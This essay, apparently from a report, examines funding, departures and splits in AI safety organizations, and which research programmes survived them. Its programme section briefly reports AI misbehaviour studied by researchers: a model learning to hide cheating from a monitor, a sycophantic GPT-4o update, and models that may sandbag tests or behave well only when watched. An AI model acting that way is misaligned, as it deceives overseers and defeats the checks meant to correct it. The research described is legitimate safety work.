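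OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend on any purpose, and Karnofsky would join the board. He and another director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy got no shares. It explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant rested on this influence. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and so far this prediction looks excellent.

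The same page disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure lets readers be more sceptical, but it doesn't remove any bias. Amodei had also helped review MIRI's papers the year before, so an employee of the organization that got $30 million had helped assess one that got $500,000. He may have been fair to both, but in a less tightly knit field Open Philanthropy could have asked someone else.

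Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so the real benefit to OpenAI must be a public endorsement from people who worried about AI risk.

This seemed plausible after OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges. But OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy probably supplied more than a fifth of the total. Six months after the grant, Musk also threatened to stop giving. Hoffman underestimated how useful the money was. This strengthens the critics' broader complaint, because a donor worried about AI risk helped keep a leading AI developer going.

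The grant's defenders can argue that OpenAI would have found money elsewhere and that having one worried director was better than having none. In a later interview, Karnofsky described the board seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said it is hard to establish what any one director changed.

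The public record contains little evidence that Karnofsky changed much. The board created the capped-profit company despite his doubts. After Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, $10 million a year was too little to get much attention. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. The board seat was reasonable to try, but $30 million was a lot to pay for it when the other directors could outvote him.

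### The collapse of FTX

For a while Open Philanthropy had a serious rival in the Future Fund, a grant programme that Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a "delirious summer" when people from effective altruist groups in Oxford kept flying to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away much more.

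FTX collapsed that November after customers discovered it couldn't return their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and many groups never received what it had promised them. Those that had already received money feared they would have to return it, because a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made shortly before failing. Habryka reported in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruist projects, had asked a court to approve a $22.5 million settlement, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. Someone replied that the charity had already secured the money, but didn't say from whom.

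FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. Anthropic kept the $500 million because it had sold shares instead of accepting a gift. The collapse therefore hurt safety charities much more than it hurt Anthropic, regardless of whose research was better.

### The 2024 withdrawal

The loss of FTX left many groups even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy, announced that the couple's foundation would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default stop expanding into new ones for now. The author apologized to the affected groups but pointed out that Moskovitz gave more to the author's favourite causes than anyone else in the world.

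A cut that is small for a donor can be disastrous for the recipient. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, lost all its Open Philanthropy funding. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone as saying that two of its three biggest funders were now gone. The remaining one was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Tallinn's money. Lightcone believed that most Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still considered LessWrong very much worth funding, which would mean the donors overruled their own experts.

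Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, blamed the retreat on Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* he said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024 a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's image, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't talk to him enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka had just lost a lot of money because of the decision. Part of the retreat clearly came earlier. *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*, from Open Philanthropy, lists nearly $3 million over two years, including $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong.

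Habryka says the earlier cut was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help other donors give to AI safety. This was perverse, because the programme might have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Moskovitz and Tuna had a reasonable case for withdrawing funding. It was their money, and critics hold donors responsible for whatever a recipient does or says. LessWrong lets people argue about almost anything, so its donors can be blamed for opinions they may detest. Moskovitz and Tuna also kept funding most AI safety work. They clearly had the right to stop funding a group, but this means a group can do good work and still lose its funding.

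Lightcone survived on other donations. In December 2025, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) asked for about $2 million to get through another year.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed with money it hadn't been able to spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, including extinction. Sandberg, one of its first researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in the early years staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. The reinsurer Amlin, for instance, provided £0.9 million for research on the models that insurers use to predict catastrophes.

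Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the institute's main funders had given it by 2016. Much of the money stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and in 2020 froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Staff once counted the emails it took to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and there were 308. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

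Oxford has said only that it regularly reviews how it organizes research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. Former staff partly blamed Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute didn't put enough effort into university politics.

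In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 became public. He repudiated it, and Oxford suspended him for months before concluding that he didn't hold racist views. By his account, the university said the email had nothing to do with his institute's closure. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, stayed open after Bostrom's institute closed, so the faculty probably didn't object to the whole subject.

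The institute's donors may have made the quarrel worse, although lack of money didn't close the institute. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, but generous grants with few conditions meant that the institute didn't have to care about such papers. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff interviewed by Ough said this request was poorly received. The institute's AI governance team found a better solution by becoming an independent organization in 2021, where it could use donors' money to pay for staff without the faculty's permission.

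### How much money, and for what

Nobody publishes complete accounts for AI safety. Anyone who wants a total has to add up published grants and decide which ones count. These are Open Philanthropy's grants to the organizations discussed above:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | 1 year | General support, mainly for mathematical theory |
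| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years | General support and a board seat |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | £1.6 million | Not given | General support |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | 3 years | General support |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | £13.3 million | Not given | Research and expansion; much of it unspent |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | 2 years | General support |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million | 2 years | General support |
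| 2023 | Lightcone | $2.96 million | 2 years | LessWrong, new projects and an exit grant |

The dollar grants in the table total $47.6 million if the grant to OpenAI is counted as safety funding and $17.6 million if it is left out. Counting the whole grant would be generous, because most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on making AI more capable. The Future of Humanity Institute also worked on pandemics and philosophy. General grants are hard to divide by research area because the recipient decides how to spend them.

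Companies reveal even less. The computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, for example, had no public price. But even a small share of the companies' budgets would now exceed these grants. One per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 was $300 million, about 20 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in the four grants. Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic spends on safety, or how much of that it would spend anyway to make its products reliable.

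AI companies have also created a new kind of donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, not cash it can give away. In one recent round of grants, the foundation gave $40.5 million to nonprofits that work on civic engagement and job training, which the head of another foundation called "an embarrassingly small amount of money". If the OpenAI Foundation becomes a major funder of AI safety, researchers who think OpenAI should slow down or stop will be asking for money from a donor whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

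## Principle, power or money as the cause of splits

Donors can make a split possible by paying for a new organization, but their money doesn't explain why people want to leave the old one. People who leave usually cite a principle, while their former colleagues tend to suspect ambition or greed. Each motive should lead people to leave in different circumstances. People who split over principle should leave when their organization changes direction, even if they lose money or rank. People who want power should leave after losing a fight over who is in charge, and people who want money should leave when investors will pay them to compete.

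Economists and sociologists have studied similar break-ups in car companies, chipmakers, churches and protest movements. Their theories suggest that principle, power and money usually combine to cause splits.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving and complain first, and leaders have more reason to listen if they think the complainers might go. On this theory, people leave when they stop expecting complaints to work.

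Hirschman originally treated exit as nearly free for anyone who wasn't loyal, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay with the same main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he added that using voice can itself be a benefit. But exit was far from free at OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that leaving an organization (exit) and having a say in its decisions (voice) both involve some loss. Leaders can prevent an exit by changing their policy, and members who have a voice get a share of the loss the organization avoids when they stay. In this model, many splits look like failed bargains. Sam Altman tried to bargain with Dario Amodei in 2019, but Amodei left a year later. A concession only works if the other person believes it, and Amodei no longer trusted Altman.

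### Klepper and Thompson's model

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, the economists Klepper and Thompson (2009) collected the histories of companies whose founders had left car, semiconductor and laser firms to start them. They call all of these companies "spinoffs", whether or not the old firm agreed to the new company.

Many stories of splits in other industries sound similar to those in AI. Ransom Olds gave a wealthy businessman, Samuel Smith, control of his car company in exchange for the money it needed to enter the industry. He clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and they forced him out in 1904. He then founded a rival, Reo, with money from some of his old stockholders. Eight employees left Shockley's semiconductor company in 1957 to found Fairchild, and people from Fairchild later started 24 more companies, including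 Intel and AMD.

Klepper and Thompson attribute eight of the 13 leading Silicon Valley spinoffs up to 1986 at least partly to management conflict, five to a disagreement over strategy, and two to stock options. Fairchild had both a conflict and a disagreement. They think the founders mainly wanted to pursue ideas they believed in. But their evidence includes the founders' testimony, and founders of chip companies have the same reasons as founders of AI companies to talk about ideas instead of money.

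Their model treats a company's strategy as a number, x. The best possible strategy is another number, θ, which nobody knows. The company is worth

A − (x − θ)²

where A is its value if it gets the strategy exactly right. Each manager has an estimate of θ, and the company follows an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager who left could follow their own estimate instead, and expects to gain the square of the gap between that estimate and the company's strategy. The manager leaves once this gain reaches k, the cost of starting a firm.

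Suppose 0 means that an AI company works only on products and 10 means that it works only on safety. One manager thinks the right number is 6 and has 20% of the influence. Everyone else thinks it is 2. The company chooses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. The gap is 3.2, and its square is 10.24. If k is 12, the manager stays, but any of these changes would be enough to make them leave:

- The manager becomes more worried and moves from 6 to 7. The company moves to 3, the gap grows to 4, and its square is 16.
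- The manager's influence falls from 20% to 5%. The company moves to 2.2, the gap grows to 3.8, and its square is 14.44.
- An investor offers help, and k falls from 12 to 10.

Disagreement, loss of influence and new funding correspond roughly to principle, power and money. In the model, nobody leaves without a disagreement, but the disagreement can stay the same for years until someone loses influence or finds an investor. There may then be no good answer to which of the three caused the split. Money matters even when nobody is greedy, because it lets people act on a disagreement they already have.

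Managers who shared their evidence and knew how reliable it was would come to agree, so the model has to include a reason for the disagreement to last. Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the others, who can't tell. The person who leaves therefore usually has the better idea, a result they admit is "virtually built into the model". But other models, including an earlier one of theirs, produce the same departures by assuming that everyone is overconfident. Founders will give very similar interviews whether they left because they had better judgment than their colleagues or because they were too sure of themselves.

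Klepper and Thompson built their model to explain patterns that researchers had found in several industries. Successful firms produce more spinoffs. In some industries, including cars and semiconductors, the spinoff rate rises until a firm is about 14 years old and then falls. The rate also rises around the time of a takeover or a change of chief executive, which the model attributes to new bosses often reducing the influence of the old managers.

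The AI cases partly fit this pattern. In its first ten years, OpenAI became very successful and lost many senior people. Ben Goertzel gave up his title the year after the Singularity Institute changed leaders, and MIRI's agent foundations team left the year after MIRI got a new chief executive. DeepMind doesn't fit, because no large group left after Google bought it. Its managers kept control of daily work, so they may not have lost much influence in the takeover.

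The Amodeis fit the model least well, because they had been gaining influence, which under the model should have made them less likely to leave. The model also assumes that managers tell each other honestly what they think. That is reasonable for a dispute over transistors, but at OpenAI the chief executive's honesty was one of the main points of dispute.

In *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, Thompson and Chen (2011) point out that people also start companies to carry on with old ideas that their employer is abandoning. This describes MIRI's theorists better than Klepper and Thompson's model does. They wanted to keep doing mathematics, but MIRI changed direction. Goertzel likewise carried on with OpenCog after the Singularity Institute lost interest.

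### Factions in social movements

Most of these organizations were nonprofits or campaigns when they divided, and sociologists have studied how such groups split. According to Kretschmer's review in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, Deborah Balser compared four movement organizations and concluded that outside events can drive factions, including new political opportunities, government repression, changes in funding and relations with other groups. MIRI, for example, lost its theorists by turning to policy after the release of ChatGPT.

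Kretschmer also reports that movements split more when money and public support are plentiful, because people have less reason to settle their differences and a new group can support itself. Of the 13 main departures and dismissals between 2010 and 2025, eight happened after ChatGPT came out. This fits her theory, but the field also had far more employees by then, so the chance that any one employee would leave may not have risen.

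Some people leave because they already belong to another group. The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, lost many members with ties to labour unions when it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have invalidated legal protections for working women that the unions had fought for. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) recounts that an Ohio faction had already left over abortion and later formed a group for women uncomfortable with such polarizing issues. By contrast, the founders of Stop AI split from PauseAI because they wanted to be more confrontational.

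A group's structure also affects whether it splits. William Gamson studied 53 protest groups and found that centralized ones with a clear hierarchy were best at avoiding splits. But the AI cases suggest that strong leaders may just replace splits with expulsions. Google's hierarchy stopped its Ethical AI team from breaking away as a group, but only because Google got rid of both of the team's leaders. Eliezer Yudkowsky kept control of SL4 by banning Richard Loosemore.

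George, in *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery*, found something similar when she compared four American Protestant denominations in the nineteenth century. Denominations divided over slavery when their leaders couldn't repress abolitionism, and particular theological views didn't explain which ones divided. An organization that holds together may therefore have silenced the people who disagreed rather than settled its disagreements.

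### Ten cases compared

The stated reasons below come from the people or organizations involved. The columns on conflict, stakes and funding are the author's judgements, and someone who knows the cases well could reasonably disagree with several of those judgements.

| Case | Stated reason | Documented personal conflict (judgement) | Money or control at stake (judgement) | Outside funding available to leavers (judgement) | New organization |
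|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel leaves his Singularity Institute post, 2010 | Institute dropped OpenCog | Mild | Support for OpenCog | Little | None; OpenCog continued |
| Musk leaves OpenAI, 2018 | Possible conflict with Tesla | Severe | Control of OpenAI | Yes, his own fortune | xAI, five years later |
| Amodeis and others leave OpenAI, 2020–21 | Different vision of safe AI research | Severe | Authority and credit | Yes, $124 million | Anthropic |
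| Google removes Gebru, 2020 | Google: she resigned. She: fired for criticism | Yes, with managers | Control over publishing | Yes, $3.7 million | DAIR, a year later |
| OpenAI's board fires Altman, 2023 | "Not consistently candid" | Severe | Control of OpenAI | Yes, from Microsoft | None; he returned |
| Barnes's team leaves ARC, 2023 | Testing had become a separate project | None known | Little | Yes, from donors | METR |
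| Sutskever leaves OpenAI, 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Severe | Influence he had already lost | Yes, from investors | Safe Superintelligence |
| Theorists leave MIRI, 2024 | MIRI's turn to policy | None known | Support for their research | Unclear | None; independent work |
| Kirchner and Reichstadter leave PauseAI, 2024 | Wanted nonviolent lawbreaking | Some | Little | Little known | Stop AI |
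| Three researchers leave Epoch AI, 2025 | Wanted to speed up automation | None known beforehand | Shares in a start-up | Yes, from investors | Mechanize |

Nearly every case except METR involved a real disagreement about what the organization should do or how its leaders behaved. But the disagreements were often old. Yudkowsky and Goertzel, for instance, were at odds before Goertzel got his title. Disagreements over principle therefore explain who was likely to leave better than when they left.

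People often left shortly after losing influence. Musk's co-founders had refused his terms, Sutskever had failed to remove Altman, and Goertzel and MIRI's theorists had each seen their organization lose interest in their work. The Amodeis are the main exception.

Money did most to determine what happened after a split. In seven cases, those leaving clearly had money available, and six of those cases led to a new organization. Only one of the other three did, producing Stop AI, and a protest group costs very little to start. This pattern is partly circular, though. Anthropic's founders clearly could raise money, because they did, but MIRI's theorists may have turned down offers they never mentioned.

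There is less evidence that people left to get rich. *Hot take*, a forum post written soon after Jan Leike left OpenAI, suggests in a postscript that Anthropic's founders may have wanted a company of their own and used concern about safety as a rationalization. This is hard to test, since someone can believe in a cause and also want to profit from it. The post also suggests that Leike and Sutskever may simply have lost influence after a failed coup, which is plausible for Sutskever. Mechanize's founders have the most obvious commercial motive in the table, but they were openly sceptical about AI risk well before they had a company to promote.

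The four severe conflicts all happened at OpenAI, the only organization in the table whose leaders had to testify about one another. In all three voluntary exits from OpenAI, the public explanation was much milder than what came out later, so "none known" for other organizations is only weak evidence that there was no conflict.

The ten cases also aren't independent. Altman was involved in four of them, and Sutskever played a large part in three. If one very difficult relationship explains several cases, it would be a mistake to generalize from them to AI companies as a whole. And because the table includes only departures and expulsions, it can't show how often disagreement, lost influence or available funding leads to a split.

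A proper test would start with a list of organizations and check which ones split. *Why split?* does something like this for 112 organizations in the Middle East that represent ethnic groups, examining whether leadership structure, legal status, tactics, state violence and outside support affect splits. There may be too few AI safety organizations for a similar statistical study, but even a simple count that included organizations that did not split would help.

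### The people who stayed

Kretschmer warns that conflict looks more destructive than it is, because outsiders notice only the conflicts that an organization's rules failed to manage. AI organizations have managed plenty of others. DeepMind's leaders argued with Google for years over independence and kept working there. Epoch AI continued with staff who hold a range of views on AI risk, and MIRI published an employee's dissent from its new strategy. Even by Kokotajlo's count, more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers were still there in August 2024.

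Some of those who stayed presumably agreed with the company. Others may have needed the salary, hoped to change things or liked their colleagues. Klepper and Thompson mention another good reason to stay, which is that someone who stays can see how the disagreement develops and still leave later, whereas returning after leaving is much harder. Their model leaves this out to keep the mathematics manageable.

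*Hot take* makes the case for staying more bluntly. It argues that people worried about AI keep dividing into "sects" to preserve their purity, and so lose the money, computing power and status they need for influence. It says they should work with people they distrust and save their alarm for when AGI is much closer. The post gets some facts wrong, such as saying that Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found METR. Its prediction that Anthropic would lose relevance because it could never match the computing power of OpenAI or DeepMind also turned out to be badly wrong.

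The replies mostly discussed whether outsiders can have influence. One commenter argued that METR had changed how the big laboratories behave, and that an outsider can have more influence than one of a company's many employees. When the author asked for evidence, someone answered, "I work at DeepMind and have been influenced by METR." The author still expected companies to ignore METR whenever its advice hurt their business.

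Both sides can find support in later events. For its 2026 study of four companies' internal models, METR got access that few of the companies' own employees could have arranged, but only on the companies' terms. The argument for staying has a similar weakness, because a company may no longer need an employee who has waited for the right moment to object.

### Studies of the AI safety community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the epistemic culture of the wider community these people belong to, meaning its shared ways of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The paper traces how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It then examines how these ideas spread and develop through online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research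 papers and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues' account suggests why splitting is so easy, although they weren't trying to explain splits. Someone who leaves an organization can stay in the community. They can read the same forums, get advice from the same people and apply to the same donors, and another laboratory may hire them within weeks, as Anthropic hired Leike. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, the community lowers k. This also helps explain why people were so angry about Mechanize, whose founders seemed to be leaving the community as well as their employer.

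The study deliberately describes one community and doesn't explore parallel ones in depth, such as researchers who work on the harms AI already causes. It is therefore less useful for understanding the dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who was one of those researchers.

The boundary between the two is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people and organizations in the field tend to talk about AI safety. It would also make Gebru and Margaret Mitchell safety researchers and place their dismissals in any history of the field's splits, which many people on either side would find odd.

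Ahmed has since become more critical. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarizes her view that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. Her point about urgency helps explain why people who expect AGI within a few years won't spend those years trying to win an argument at work. But the urgency could still be justified, and AI has advanced very quickly. Hostility to China doesn't explain these splits well, since OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google and the Amodeis left because of Altman.

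People closer to the community have made related criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths could be that universities are fairly good at accommodating disagreement. Two professors in neighbouring offices can work on incompatible theories for decades, while a company that can afford only one enormous training run has to choose how to do it.

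*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study from inside the AI safety community, asked participants whether the community had made any big mistakes or was making them now. The interviewer also asked them to rely on their own understanding as much as possible and not defer to others' opinions. This was sensible because members of the community read the same forums, but it couldn't remove the influence of what they had already read. The interviews ended in February 2024, three months before Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI.

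## Which research programmes survived the splits

When researchers leave an organization, their work can go with them, carry on without them or stop. A research programme is a line of work that several people pursue with similar methods and the same aim. It has clearly survived if people still work on it, receive funding for it and publish their findings, and companies use the results in the AI they release. Nobody has full funding figures, so the other three measures matter more here.

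The most useful recent survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts about 800 links into programmes and estimates how many people work full-time on many of them. Its compilers said they were specialists in almost none of the research and spent about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this research, paid for the survey. A commenter found that one entry had correct links but three invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The survey's estimates can show that one programme is much bigger than another, but small differences between them mean little.

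Measuring a programme by its staff can also give a very different result from measuring it by its public results. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were adjusting models' behaviour at AI companies, but listed only 16 public results on doing this after a model's main training. It listed ten on agent foundations, which has a tiny fraction of the staff.

### Learning from human feedback

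Nobody can easily write a formula for a good backflip, but people know one when they see it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A program called a reward model learned to score clips in a way that matched people's choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

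e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A person should prefer a clip that scores two points more than another about 88% of the time. The AI then practised getting high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT came out of the same work. That year, Anthropic and DeepMind also published assistants trained on human feedback.

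Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the splits. Anthropic's founders continued to use it after leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI kept using it after Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and John Schulman had left too. In late 2022 Anthropic had an AI make many of the comparisons between responses, using written principles, and other companies now mix human judgements with automatic ones.

This is the most widely used of the five programmes. It has a weakness as a safety method, because people reward answers they like, including flattering ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Companies would pay for this work even if they had no interest in preventing extinction, so funding it is weak evidence that they care about safety.

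### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, without relying on its output. If they succeed, they might catch a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being watched.

Chris Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google Brain, then led a team at OpenAI that found small groups of artificial neurons which detect curves or cars in pictures. Olah left OpenAI with the Amodeis and built a larger team at Anthropic. In 2025 this team traced how a Claude model writes rhyming verse and found that it picks the rhyming word before it writes the line.

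OpenAI kept working on interpretability. Arb Research's survey lists an interpretability team there and a 2025 OpenAI paper that found internal features linked to a model's bad behaviour. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, leads Google DeepMind's team. Arb estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering, the most ambitious kind of interpretability, and lists about 200 results across interpretability as a whole, some more than once.

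Interpretability is a large programme that has kept its staff and money, but its researchers disagree about what it can achieve. Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a few "features" at a time, in the hope that people can understand each one. In March 2025 Nanda's team, one of the main interpretability groups, reported that a much simpler tool was better at spotting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team has lowered its ambitions and now argues for using whatever tools help with a particular safety problem, rather than trying to understand a whole model.

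### Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

Human feedback stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisor.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. The judge might not be able to check a whole argument, but could check the one step where the debaters disagreed. The proposal depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Beth Barnes and Christiano later found a serious problem with it. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it.

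All four left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind and then to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and kept working on debate. In 2025 he and a DeepMind colleague published a version of debate meant to deal with the problem. In this version, one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

OpenAI's Superalignment team tried another method, weak-to-strong generalization. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, as a stand-in for people training something smarter than themselves. GPT-4 often did much better than its teacher, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. At least seven of the paper's 12 authors had left by August 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named five of them among that year's departures: the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, along with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey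 Wu. She also reported Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that some remaining safety staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Baker's paper on oversight showed that GPT-4o could read a more capable model's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when the researchers penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

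Oversight research has survived, but few people work on it. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 80 people work across four kinds of it, not counting debate. It also says OpenAI has no named successor to the Superalignment team and no public plan for alignment. Leike leads a team working on oversight at Anthropic.

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small theory group, formed a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, quotes its founders as saying that the experiments at AI companies were unlikely to give people confidence in a superintelligent system before it was trained. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he was publicizing a criticism of his own company's approach.

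### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help build a biological weapon, break into computers or copy itself to another machine. A company or government can use the results to decide when to stop or add safeguards.

Barnes continued this work after leaving OpenAI, first at ARC and then at METR. Companies also set up their own testing teams, and their safety policies now tie precautions to the test results. Governments took up the work as well. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts system evaluations first in its chapter on assessing risk and gives loss of control its own section.

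*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 56 results on capabilities, autonomy, weapons and self-replication, and nine more on whether models deliberately do badly on tests. That possibility casts doubt on the other 56, because a test for dangerous abilities is useless if a model can hide them. The testing programme is healthy as an institution, but its results may become less trustworthy as models improve.

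### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs, make decisions and pursue goals. One problem is how an AI could be sure that a rewritten version of itself would keep the same goals. A solution would be very valuable if it applied to real AI, but nobody has yet used the mathematics to make a released model safer.

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations was MIRI's main research from 2013 until 2017, when the institute moved to a more engineering-heavy programme. MIRI kept the agent foundations team at the same size without trying to expand it. MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it and the team would be "parting ways". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to yield much in time. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus,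 or housing it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, put it more bluntly. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of the first half of the year in the discussions that led to this, and then looking for grants and jobs. This makes his departure look more like a redundancy than a resignation. MIRI could have afforded to keep the team, since that December it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Its leaders had lost faith in the research and have since moved further away from it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news that also covers jobs, robots and privacy.

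Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether this was a disaster. A MIRI staff member told one critic that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this research to keep paying for it, though the staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed. Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, deciding that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organization that didn't believe in them.

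Some agent foundations research has continued outside MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly at MIRI, each have work in the 2025 survey. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day conference for about 35 people in March 2026, the third in a series. Demski also taught at AFFINE, a 2026 seminar for 30 people at a chateau in Bohemia. Its organizers wanted participants to think about the hardest parts of alignment without having to produce anything. According to a participant quoted in *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organizers stopped the event halfway through because people were trying too hard to produce results. They have planned a second seminar for January and want to start a longer fellowship.

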